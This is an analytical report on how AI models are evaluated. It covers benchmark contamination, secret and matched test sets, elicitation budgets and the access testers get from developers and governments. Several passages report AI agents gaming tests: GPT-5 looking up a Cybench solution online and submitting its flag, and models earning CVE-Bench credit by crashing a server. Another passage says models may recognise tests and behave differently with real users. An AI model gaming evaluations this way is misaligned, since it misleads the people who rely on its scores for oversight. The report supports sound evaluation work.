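The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best-practice document around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises third-party evaluators who want to run existing tests with automatic scoring to decide what they want to learn before they choose a benchmark. A company testing a hiring tool, for example, may care most about not missing strong candidates or about filtering out weak ones, and the two aims need different measures.

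The most specific advice, on elicitation, is that an evaluator should explore with two to five test items, use perhaps 70% to 80% of the items to improve the prompts and settings, and keep the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. Improving a prompt on the same questions used for the final score will probably inflate that score. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

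The members also agreed that evaluators should check judge models against human scores on a representative sample and keep full transcripts. The records should include the version of the test code and the company that hosted the model, because the same model can perform differently on different hosts.

The document does not cover tests of agents, red teaming, or studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful. These make up much of the work of institutes that look for dangerous abilities. It also doesn't explain how to build a new test or interpret a result, so it offers no pass mark to the Japanese companies that wanted one. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) identifies agents as the next priority.

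The network says it does not yet know whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice, or which steps an evaluator with little money should take first. France's institute gave a partial answer in a companion article, which proposed starting from the decision the test will inform and using light tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible about a test while withholding details that could help an attacker or contaminate future tests.

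The document names Inspect and Moonshot as suitable software without recommending one over the other. Two institutes could follow all its advice and still produce scores that are not comparable, because they used different agents or prompts.

### Does each country need its own toolkit?

Local knowledge improves a test. One prompt in the second joint exercise treated a use of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as a possible copyright violation. The Canadian markers pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping with the request would not have been a violation there. Japan's task force wants test data that reflects Japanese ideas of public order and morality. Native speakers also caught judge models' mistakes that an English-speaking team would probably have missed.

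All of this requires local tasks and local markers, which a country can contribute to someone else's framework. Kenya's institute wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third joint exercise, which Singapore ran on Moonshot, and a separate Kenyan toolkit would not have improved the tasks.

The argument from sovereignty is harder to dismiss, because a country can write tasks for a test without controlling it. Adan and colleagues distinguish authority over a test's design from authority over the computers, money and model access needed to run it. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya went from marking answers to writing tasks, but there is no record of it running a model in any of the exercises. There is also no record of Canada, a rich country, doing so, so national income does not fully explain which countries ran the models. The published records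 do not show whether Kenya or Canada wanted a larger part.

France's experience suggests that an institute running its own tests can also try out improvements to them. Under the standard instructions, the judge model had to work out whether each task was malicious before marking the agent's response, although the testers already knew the answer. France wrote simpler instructions and used them in a complete run on a model it hosted itself. An institute that only received transcripts could have spotted the problem, but it would have had to ask someone else to do the new run. For this, France needed computing power and a model more than a national framework.

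Separate toolkits also mean several teams do the same work. The Japanese companies asked for agent tests and the use of several judge models, but the joint exercise of July 2025, in which Japan took part, had already done both on Moonshot. Each new toolkit needs its own maintainers.

Incompatible results matter less for product checks than for frontier tests. A Japanese bank has little need to compare its chatbot's score with a Singaporean bank's, since the two chatbots serve different customers under different laws. But people in many countries can use the same frontier model, and governments that reached conflicting conclusions about its hacking abilities would struggle to agree on a response. The three teams in the hacking exercise reduced that risk by running the same baseline tests before each varied its own settings. They used Britain's framework with an American version of Cybench,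 and their joint analysis included work by Canada, Kenya and South Korea.

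## Test questions, secrecy and contamination

The hacking tasks that British, European and Australian testers ran in July 2025 came from public competitions. Anyone can download them, and many have solutions online. A developer that collects web pages to train a model may collect both, and the model could then solve a task from memory. The reliability of the test therefore depends on who can read the tasks as well as who wrote them.

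### How answers reach a model

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes how test questions usually get into training data. Web crawlers copy a benchmark's own files. Blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups repeat its problems in different words. Developers may also train models on sets of questions that closely resemble the test, and some deliberately include test items to raise their leaderboard rankings. Many developers try to filter out benchmark questions by searching for shared runs of words, but this can miss a paraphrase or a translation.

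A developer can also train towards a benchmark without using its questions, for example by writing thousands of similar problems or tuning the model to the expected answer format. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchmaxxing" and reserves "benchleaking" for training on the test examples. Benchmaxxing may still teach a model something useful, but the score will probably exaggerate how much.

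An agent with internet access can look up an answer during the test, which CAISI calls solution contamination. This can happen even when the test is newer than the model and so could not have leaked into its training data. In CAISI's logs, GPT-5 downloaded a write-up of a Cybench challenge, searched it for text in the flag's format and submitted what it found. Such successes were rare. NIST estimates that they occurred in at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs and at least 0.1% of the logs from SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test.

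Question sets that have circulated for years are more exposed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested web-searching agents on six medical benchmarks in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in one, MedMCQA. In the main group of these cases it answered 97.5% correctly, compared with 84.4% when its searches turned up only links to likely benchmark sources. A 13-point advantage on a quarter of the questions adds about three points to the overall score, and Wang and colleagues put the largest inflation on any of the six benchmarks at 4%. Their comparison is valid only if the leaked questions were about as hard as the others.

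Testers can block most attempts to look up answers online. CAISI decided to run its coding tests offline, and to let agents in hacking tests install software but visit only approved sites (*Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*). Leaks of test questions into training data are harder to deal with, because a tester can sometimes detect them afterwards but cannot undo them (*M-GATE*, 2026).

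### Comparing a public test with a fresh one

The most direct way to measure contamination is to write new questions as hard as the public ones and see whether scores fall. Suppose a model answers 80% of 500 public questions correctly and 70% of 200 fresh ones. The gap is 10 points, but other samples of questions would have given somewhat different gaps. The standard error describes how large that variation tends to be:

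√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 200) ≈ 0.037, or 3.7 points

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so here it runs from roughly 3 to 17 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but the true gap could be small or very large. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small fresh set. With 500 fresh questions and the same scores, the standard error would fall to 2.7 points, but that would mean writing and checking 300 more questions.

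Several things besides leaked questions could make a model score lower on fresh questions than on a public test. The fresh questions might be harder or cover slightly different topics. Their answer key might contain more mistakes, since fewer people have checked it. The developer might have tuned the model to the public test's style. A tester who compares dozens of models and reports only the largest gap in scores will sometimes report a large one that arose by chance.

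Someone starting a new benchmark can rule out the difference in difficulty by writing all the questions together and choosing at random which to publish. The published and withheld questions then differ only by chance. Training on the test's general style should raise scores on both, so a later gap in favor of the published questions would point to exposure of those questions.

### GSM1k, a matched test from 2024

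The best-known comparison of this kind used an existing benchmark, so its builders had to match new problems to the old ones in difficulty. That benchmark, GSM8k, is a set of 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that evaluates other developers' models, commissioned 1,205 new problems in the same style and called the set GSM1k. They reported the comparison in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024).

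People wrote all the new problems without help from a language model. Each writer saw three GSM8k examples and aimed for a set number of steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed the checks. The team then dropped 170 of these so that the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8k.

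GSM1k seems to have matched GSM8k closely. People asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Another group solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8k problems in 15 minutes. Two language models trained only on data from before 2021, which could not have included GSM8k, did about equally well on both sets.

The new problems were therefore no harder, yet some models scored up to 8 points lower on them. Nearly every version of Microsoft's Phi and most of the Mistral models did worse. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues considered two explanations. The leading developers might have kept their data cleaner, or strong models might be able to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. They leaned towards the second because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model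 without a drop, and the company was unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model.

The absence of a gap is therefore weak evidence that a model never saw the test, because the questions may have been too easy for exposure to help. A gap doesn't prove a leak either. Models that gave a higher probability to GSM8k's exact text tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Some gaps may have arisen because developers trained on similar problems, or chose between versions of a model by their GSM8k scores. Even the models with large gaps could reason to some extent. Phi-2 dropped by 6 points and still solved more than half of the new problems.

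### Models that recite the test

Some recent models give more direct evidence. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, from November 2026, examined four base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. The testers gave each model a few solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write other questions from the same test, with their answers, although none of them had been in the prompt.

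Across all its runs, the ERNIE model reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, along with the official solutions. One reproduced problem included the original's misspelling, "examble". The model also reproduced 80% of the GSM8k test problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and less than 1% of GSM8k, so a developer can evidently train a strong base model with far less leakage.

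The testers then marked every recited question wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's average fell by 1.5 points. ERNIE could surely have solved some of the recited problems unaided, so the lower figure is not an estimate of its ability. But the testers counted only complete matches, so they would have missed any question the model had learned in paraphrase.

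Recall is harder to establish in agents that have finished training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench. In 9 of 63 tasks, a judge model flagged K3.1 Pro for stating requirements that appeared only in the hidden scoring tests, compared with one task for its predecessor. In a separate probe, the testers asked K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for harmonizing a tune in the style of Bach, and it gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. The model could have guessed these, because choral voices have conventional ranges. An earlier report on the same model offers stronger evidence of recall, because the model kept following a hidden rule after testers edited the task to contradict it.

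The testers also ran two agents on altered versions of 89 familiar coding tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the alterations may have made the tasks harder, so familiarity may not explain the whole drop.

Another technique is to hide one of the options in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to supply it. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded much more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated questions. They sometimes succeeded on the new questions too, probably because some sets of options follow a pattern.

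### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source software projects. The model receives a description of a real fault and the code from before the repair, and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI published this selection in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and removed those they considered unfair. AI developers then widely cited it when they announced new models.

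In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. First, many of the remaining problems were faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required a particular function name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for features the model hadn't been asked to add.

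The second reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three other models for up to 15 turns per problem, varying its approach to draw out anything they had memorized. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one task and its official repair when given only the task's identification number. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment from another repair word for word. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 reproduced an exact repair from a short hint.

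An unfair test lowers the score of a model that repairs the bug correctly, while remembering the official repair can raise a model's score, because the model may then know the function name that the test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model mentioned a setting that the tests required but the description did not ask for, and correctly said that the setting belonged to a later version of the software.

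OpenAI's examples show that all three models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points this added to their scores. It had picked those 138 problems because o3 struggled with them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. If all the unaudited problems were sound, about 16% of the 500 would be faulty. That is still a serious problem when the best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. CAISI still used the benchmark two months later to test DeepSeek V4 Pro.

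OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, as a replacement. It had found some contamination there too, but less, and no model had recited a complete repair. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation less than five months later, on 8 July 2026 (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents with a human supervisor had found 200 broken tasks, and a group of engineers had found 249. By then the best models' score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

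### NIST's blind tests

A government body could instead keep the questions and run the test itself, as NIST does in its exclusive-data programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). NIST (2026) announced the programme on 27 July and placed it under a division that specialises in testing technology.

An outside organisation, the data provider, contributes a dataset that others cannot obtain and a task to perform on it. NIST keeps the data in a closed environment and does the scoring. To take part, a developer contacts NIST, signs a participation agreement and submits a model. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, any model that works with the programme's software interface and meets its rules is eligible. NIST tests models in order of arrival, as capacity allows, and publishes the scores. It protects the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a US category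 for material that is sensitive but not secret.

The data provider learns how well leading models perform on its own problem without building a harness, and the developer gets a score on unfamiliar data. Both take part voluntarily, so a developer that expects a bad result can decline.

NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the first three tests, and NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives scores for one unnamed example model. Lower scores are better on all three tests.

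| Test | What the model does | Trials | Example model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Estimates whether an image shows no dot, one or two | 641 | 0.27 (mean squared error) |
| Human genome | Decides whether all the listed genetic variants are correct | 10,000 | 0.56 (average error rate) |
| Public safety | Decides whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | 0.07 (weighted cost of errors) |

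Quantum dots are tiny structures that can hold single electrons, and the test covers one step in tuning them. In NIST's test specification (2026), the model gives a probability for each of the three states, and the score is the average squared difference between those probabilities and the reference ones. A model that ignored the image and always answered one third for each state would score 0.22 at worst. The example model did worse, scoring 0.27 with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.30. On the genome test, it also did worse than a coin toss, which would have an average error rate of 0.5.

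These results suggest that the scientific tests are hard enough to be interesting, at least for an open model from autumn 2025. The tests reveal almost nothing about frontier risks, because the model doesn't write malicious code, plan an attack or act as an agent with tools in any of the three. NIST warns that results on so few tasks should not be expected to carry over to new ones. In its road map, NIST (2026) describes an eventual programme with hundreds of tests, but says the first phase will accept only a very limited number of additional tests and models. By mid-August, only the example model's results had been posted.

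CAISI's own secret tests are closer to the frontier. Its test of DeepSeek V4 Pro included PortBench, an unpublished set of tasks in which a model rewrites a program in another language, and a restricted set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. DeepSeek's model came within one point of Claude Opus 4.6 on a well-known public science test, but trailed it by 16 points on PortBench and 17 on the puzzles. The results DeepSeek chose to publish made its model look about two months behind the frontier, while CAISI found that it was eight months behind.

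Contamination may explain part of that difference, but unlike Zhang and colleagues, CAISI was not comparing matched tests. PortBench, for example, measures a different skill from a science quiz. DeepSeek's model also did badly on a hacking test that CAISI had built from an existing university platform, and the related DeepSeek base model was among the less contaminated models in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. DeepSeek could have gotten the more flattering results just by choosing which benchmarks to report. CAISI had at least committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing any results.

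### When neither side can share

It is hard to keep both a test and a model secret, because the questions have to be run on the same computer as the model. If the tester sends questions to the developer's servers, the developer could record them. If the developer hands over the model, the tester could copy it. Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1k to the companies to test their closed models. They thought the companies were unlikely to train on it, but kept some problems in reserve in case any did.

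In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for computing across organisations that cannot share their data. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the two will study ways of running rigorous tests when the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential. One tool they plan to use is OpenMined's PySyft. Collins (2026), in *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*, explains that it lets a researcher analyse private data without seeing it or receiving a copy.

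If confidential computing worked for testing frontier models, a hospital could offer patient records as a test, or a weapons laboratory could contribute questions it would never send to a company. A developer could take part without handing over its model. But the announcement describes a research project with no results yet. NIST's example of a possible use is measuring the effects of AI on workers and productivity, which is easier than running an agent test for many hours with a full set of tools. Somebody would also still have to check whether the questions were good, because confidential computing can't show that.

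### Open tasks leak, and secret ones hide mistakes

OpenAI, an outside company with plenty of engineers, found faults in Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro. It could audit the benchmark only because it had the task descriptions, the hidden tests and the official fixes. Nobody outside CAISI can examine PortBench in this way. If a third of PortBench's tasks were broken, readers would see only a lower score.

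CAISI's experience with CVE-Bench shows that secret tests do contain such faults. An agent in this benchmark must attack a server through a particular known weakness, and CAISI uses a version with some private tasks. Several models got credit without exploiting that weakness, in one case by flooding the server with random data until it stopped responding. CAISI used its own review tool to find the problem, then began adopting fixes from the benchmark's public developers, who had been closing similar loopholes. A tester working entirely in secret would have had to find and fix everything alone.

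Publishing test questions also has drawbacks, which grow as a test gets older. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are more likely to leak than hard ones, because specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and fewer websites copy them. An old test's useful information may then come from a few hard questions that haven't leaked. If only 50 remain and a model solves half of them, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, which is too large to separate many competing models.

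Some benchmarks, such as LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, deal with leaks by regularly adding recently released questions or programming problems. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that recent publication doesn't guarantee that a question is uncontaminated. A new question may also be an old one reworded, and supplying new questions takes continuing work.

A sensible compromise is to publish the framework and keep some of the tasks secret. GSM1k was an early example. Zhang and colleagues ran it on a modified version of EleutherAI's open harness, printed 50 sample problems and promised to release the code. Anyone could check how the harness extracted an answer, so outsiders did not have to trust the researchers about everything. The researchers also promised to publish the whole dataset by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Such a promise lets outsiders look for mistakes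 once secrecy no longer matters much.

CAISI recommends something similar for transcripts. Testers can share transcripts from a representative subset of tasks, keep the other tasks as a held-out test, and give out worked solutions only on request. OpenAI suggests password-protecting public datasets and adding unique marker strings that developers can use to filter test files out of their training data. Both measures depend on developers' cooperation, and neither would stop people from discussing the answers on a forum.

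The compromise works best when the public tasks are drawn at random from the same pool as the private ones. If outsiders then find that 30% of the public tasks are broken, the builder should expect about the same share of the private tasks to be broken. An audit reveals little about the private tasks if the builder publishes only its most polished examples. The open framework is the easier part, since Inspect already runs private tasks as readily as public ones.

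### Who can keep the secret?

AI developers have the hardest time convincing others that a test is secret, because they also train the models being tested. A developer may keep its questions from competitors, and OpenAI has called for more privately written benchmarks, but outsiders still have to trust that the questions never reach the team that trains the models. The doubts are greater when a developer owns questions in a benchmark that others treat as independent, as OpenAI does with FrontierMath.

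A state institute that trains no competing model has less reason to leak its questions. It can also hold material that a company or university should not have, such as details of how weapons work. NIST offers legal protection for the data it receives, which may reassure data providers. But governments can also keep results secret for political reasons, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether the secrecy is political or needed to protect the test.

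Nonprofits and universities can also hold test questions, provided that their funding doesn't give a developer access to them. The ARC Prize Foundation calls its puzzles "semi-private" because a limited number of outsiders may have seen them. NIST reports that even CAISI built private benchmarks for its 2025 DeepSeek evaluation with academic institutions and other federal agencies. Each partner improves the questions but also increases the risk of a leak.

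Every test of a closed model on its developer's servers exposes the questions a little more, whoever owns them. For ordinary skills such as arithmetic or programming, an independent group that replaces its questions regularly can probably protect them as well as a government can. A state institute has a clearer advantage when the questions are dangerous. It could still let specialists elsewhere write many of them, as NIST does. It could also have a few outside reviewers check for broken tasks under a confidentiality agreement.

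## Model access and getting a model's best performance

A test with good, secret questions can still produce a misleading score if the tester never gets the model to do its best. A bank that underrates a chatbot this way may just buy a different one, but a government that underrates a model's hacking ability may be unprepared when criminals start using it. Getting a model's best performance, known as elicitation, depends partly on the tester's skill and budget and partly on what the developer lets the tester use. Developers therefore have an advantage in elicitation that they don't have in building a framework.

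### Why one model gets different scores

Before a run, a tester chooses the prompt, tools, scaffold, time limit, token budget, number of attempts and the machines the agent will work on. Each choice can change the score. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* explains that the benchmark therefore has a separate result for each pairing of model and agent tool.

Hardware limits can also affect a model's score. Anthropic ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six hardware settings, with the same scaffold and tasks each time. The strictest setting shut down a container as soon as it exceeded the memory or processor allowance recommended for the task, and the loosest had no limit. According to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the model scored 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting.

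Increasing resources up to about three times the recommended allowance mainly prevented crashes. The score hardly changed, because most of the agents that crashed were going to fail anyway. Beyond that, the success rate rose by almost 4 percentage points, as agents began to use methods that needed the extra memory. In one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of Python packages. Under a tight limit, the machine runs out of memory before the model writes any of its solution, while a model that does the mathematics with Python's standard library can still pass.

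The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Five times the baseline memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the testers used matching, documented setups. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to set the time, processor and memory allowances in version 4.0, so a developer's internal work has improved a public test.

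Chance can produce differences of similar size. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, analyzes 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems, made with three models and two scaffolds. Scores based on one attempt per problem varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which attempt was counted. A tester who runs each task once and finds that a new scaffold adds 2 points therefore has little evidence that the scaffold is better.

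Token budgets can have larger effects. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than most comparable published tests allow. The researchers, most of them at AISI, used one simple scaffold in Inspect and let the models submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half the attempts, the models received feedback on whether each answer was right. In the other half, they received only confirmation that the harness had saved it.

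| Benchmark | Usual budget, at most (tokens) | New budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget (points) | Gain from repeated answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
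| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two kinds of gain come from the same runs, so they overlap and should not be added together. The FrontierMath figure is also uncertain because it rests on only 12 problems, each worth about 8 points, and the gain varied widely between models.

Software tests already had large token budgets, which is probably why raising them further added so little. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a much bigger gain of about 25% on software tasks, but it measures that gain from a budget of 1 million tokens, well below the largest budgets in published tests.

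The gains from repeated answers depend on a generous marking rule, under which a model got credit if any of its answers was right, even if it later changed its answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each one was correct and 9.3 points when it was not. Someone using a model on an unsolved problem usually can't have its answers marked this way.

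### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. It fails k independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 40% in ten attempts and 92% in fifty. An attacker can often keep trying after 49 failures, and for some crimes one success is enough.

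If a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time, a tester who makes ten attempts has a 60% chance of seeing no successes, and would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Ten failures in a row are therefore poor evidence that a model cannot do something. Even a model that succeeds 26% of the time will fail all ten attempts in about one in twenty such tests.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but an average score can hide differences between tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 20 tasks and two models both average 5%. One has a 5% chance on every task, so after 50 attempts at each it will probably have solved 18 or 19 of them. The other always solves one task and never solves the rest, so after 50 attempts at each it will still have solved only one. A tester needs the results for each task to tell these models apart.

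An attacker also has to recognise the attempt that worked. A hacker can usually tell, because the stolen password opens the account. A would-be poisoner with fifty different recipes might need a laboratory to find out which one works, and testing the wrong ones could be slow, expensive or dangerous. Repeated attempts therefore probably increase the risk from hacking more than the risk from written advice about weapons.

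### How a small budget hides a dangerous ability

Evaluators can use extra tokens for more attempts or for longer ones, but some tasks require a long attempt. AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it with a limit of less than 30 million tokens. Twenty attempts of 2.5 million tokens each would use 50 million tokens in total and probably all fail, because repeated attempts don't help when the limit is too low for the model to finish.

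A fixed token budget tends to cut off the longest and hardest tasks first. AISI and the security company Irregular studied this on their private hacking tasks, using much larger budgets than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. If a company had promised stronger safeguards for any model that reached 20%, the 2-million-token test would not trigger them.

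Small token budgets can also make progress look slower. AISI estimates models' time horizons for hacking. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. For the best models, the estimate rises from roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Across models released over the previous year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. An official relying on the smaller budget would have underestimated both the current danger and how fast it was growing.

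In the network's joint hacking exercise of July 2025, doubling the budget to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. Until about November 2025, according to AISI, many models stopped improving early because they lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. A budget that was adequate for those models can be much too small for their successors, so someone has to recheck it with each generation.

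A state institute can easily afford to give models a large token budget and several attempts at each task. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of the 71 hacking tasks in the study by McFadyen and colleagues would cost about $3,500 per model. An attacker with a 5% chance per attempt would need 20 attempts on average, or about $200. However, AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of points, so the cost of testing rises quickly at the top end.

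Testers can reduce the risk of a misleading result by plotting success against tokens used. If the curve is still rising when the token budget runs out, the score is only a lower limit on what the model can do. A flat curve is more reassuring, although a better scaffold might still raise the score. AISI is now trying to define the smallest budget that gives a useful answer, and to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

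### What developers can use

A company can test its model in ways that an ordinary customer cannot. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside access into three levels. With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and sees the output. Grey-box access adds some view of the model's internal calculations, or the ability to train it further on the tester's own data. White-box access lets the tester examine and change those calculations directly.

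Even black-box access can be much better than what the public gets. A developer can supply a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and switch off the filters that block dangerous prompts and answers. Without these changes, a tester may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability, and so underestimate what a criminal could do with the model after getting around its safeguards. Access to the model's full reasoning also helps, because a tester can often see from it whether the model tried and failed or decided not to try.

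Testers can better estimate the most a model could do if they train it further. This is especially important for an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads it can also train it. Testers who can directly read the probabilities behind a model's choice of words need fewer runs to get a precise estimate.

Information about how a model was trained helps a tester decide where to look. If a company filtered virology papers out of the training data, a tester might check whether any got through, perhaps in another language. Apollo Research acknowledges that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders could feasibly learn, but argues that outsiders can build specialised expertise and apply it to several companies' models. A state institute with access to several developers has the same advantage.

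Developers also have early copies, so they can begin testing while a model is still in training, fix their harness when something breaks, and compare successive versions. The version an evaluator receives can affect the result. Anthropic gave AISI two copies of Mythos Preview at different times, and AISI found that the later one scored higher. The later copy was also the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks from start to finish. If AISI had received only the earlier copy, it would have underestimated the model.

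Finally, a developer can reserve computers for its tests. Anthropic noticed that its pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, although it did not measure the effect. An outside tester who shares those servers with paying customers can't easily avoid the problem.

Developers' access is becoming more valuable as models get better at recognising tests. A model that behaves well because it has noticed a test may behave differently with real users. Apollo Research therefore argues that external testers need deeper access, including white-box access.

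### What governments know

Governments have knowledge that companies may not be able to get. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that outside testing may be particularly useful in highly specialised or classified areas, where developers may lack the data or expertise. For example, a company's biologist can check a model's answer against published research, but an official with the right clearance may also know which step stopped a real weapons programme and whether the answer would have solved the problem.

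In the United States, CAISI could draw on such knowledge through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across the government. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, these experts regularly give feedback, and officials from other agencies may take part in the tests. The agreements also support testing on classified systems.

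AISI has timed human experts on more than a third of its narrower hacking tasks, which helps it translate a model's score into hours of skilled work. A company could pay for the same exercise, but AISI can use one set of timings to compare models from competing developers.

The two kinds of knowledge are most useful together. A test will reveal little about a model's weapons capabilities if the model refuses to answer a weapons laboratory's secret questions, or if the company tests an unrestricted version but asks only questions from textbooks.

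### Access by agreement

Most outside testers get access because a developer agrees to provide it. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to renegotiated ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. NIST says developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. CAISI could therefore test at least some models in ways the public could not.

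AISI also depends on developers' cooperation, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute does not seek to mandate requirements for them. The public cannot easily find out how much access AISI has. When a member of Parliament asked in January 2026 which companies had provided their latest models before release, the minister replied that the government does not give a running commentary on such tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

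The weakness of this arrangement became obvious in September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, responded that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth". The government pointed out that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

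Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that AISI would not get either company's new models. The Trump administration had asked the developers not to share them with Britain before release, and it dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph story cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). AISI's tasks, staff and software did not change during this time, but without the models it could not have run any pre-deployment tests.

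Private testers face similar uncertainty. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their companies with privileges like those of employees. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues welcome independent testing but note that it still relies on the goodwill of a few companies. They also report early tension over what the embedded evaluators may publish.

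### Access by law in the European Union

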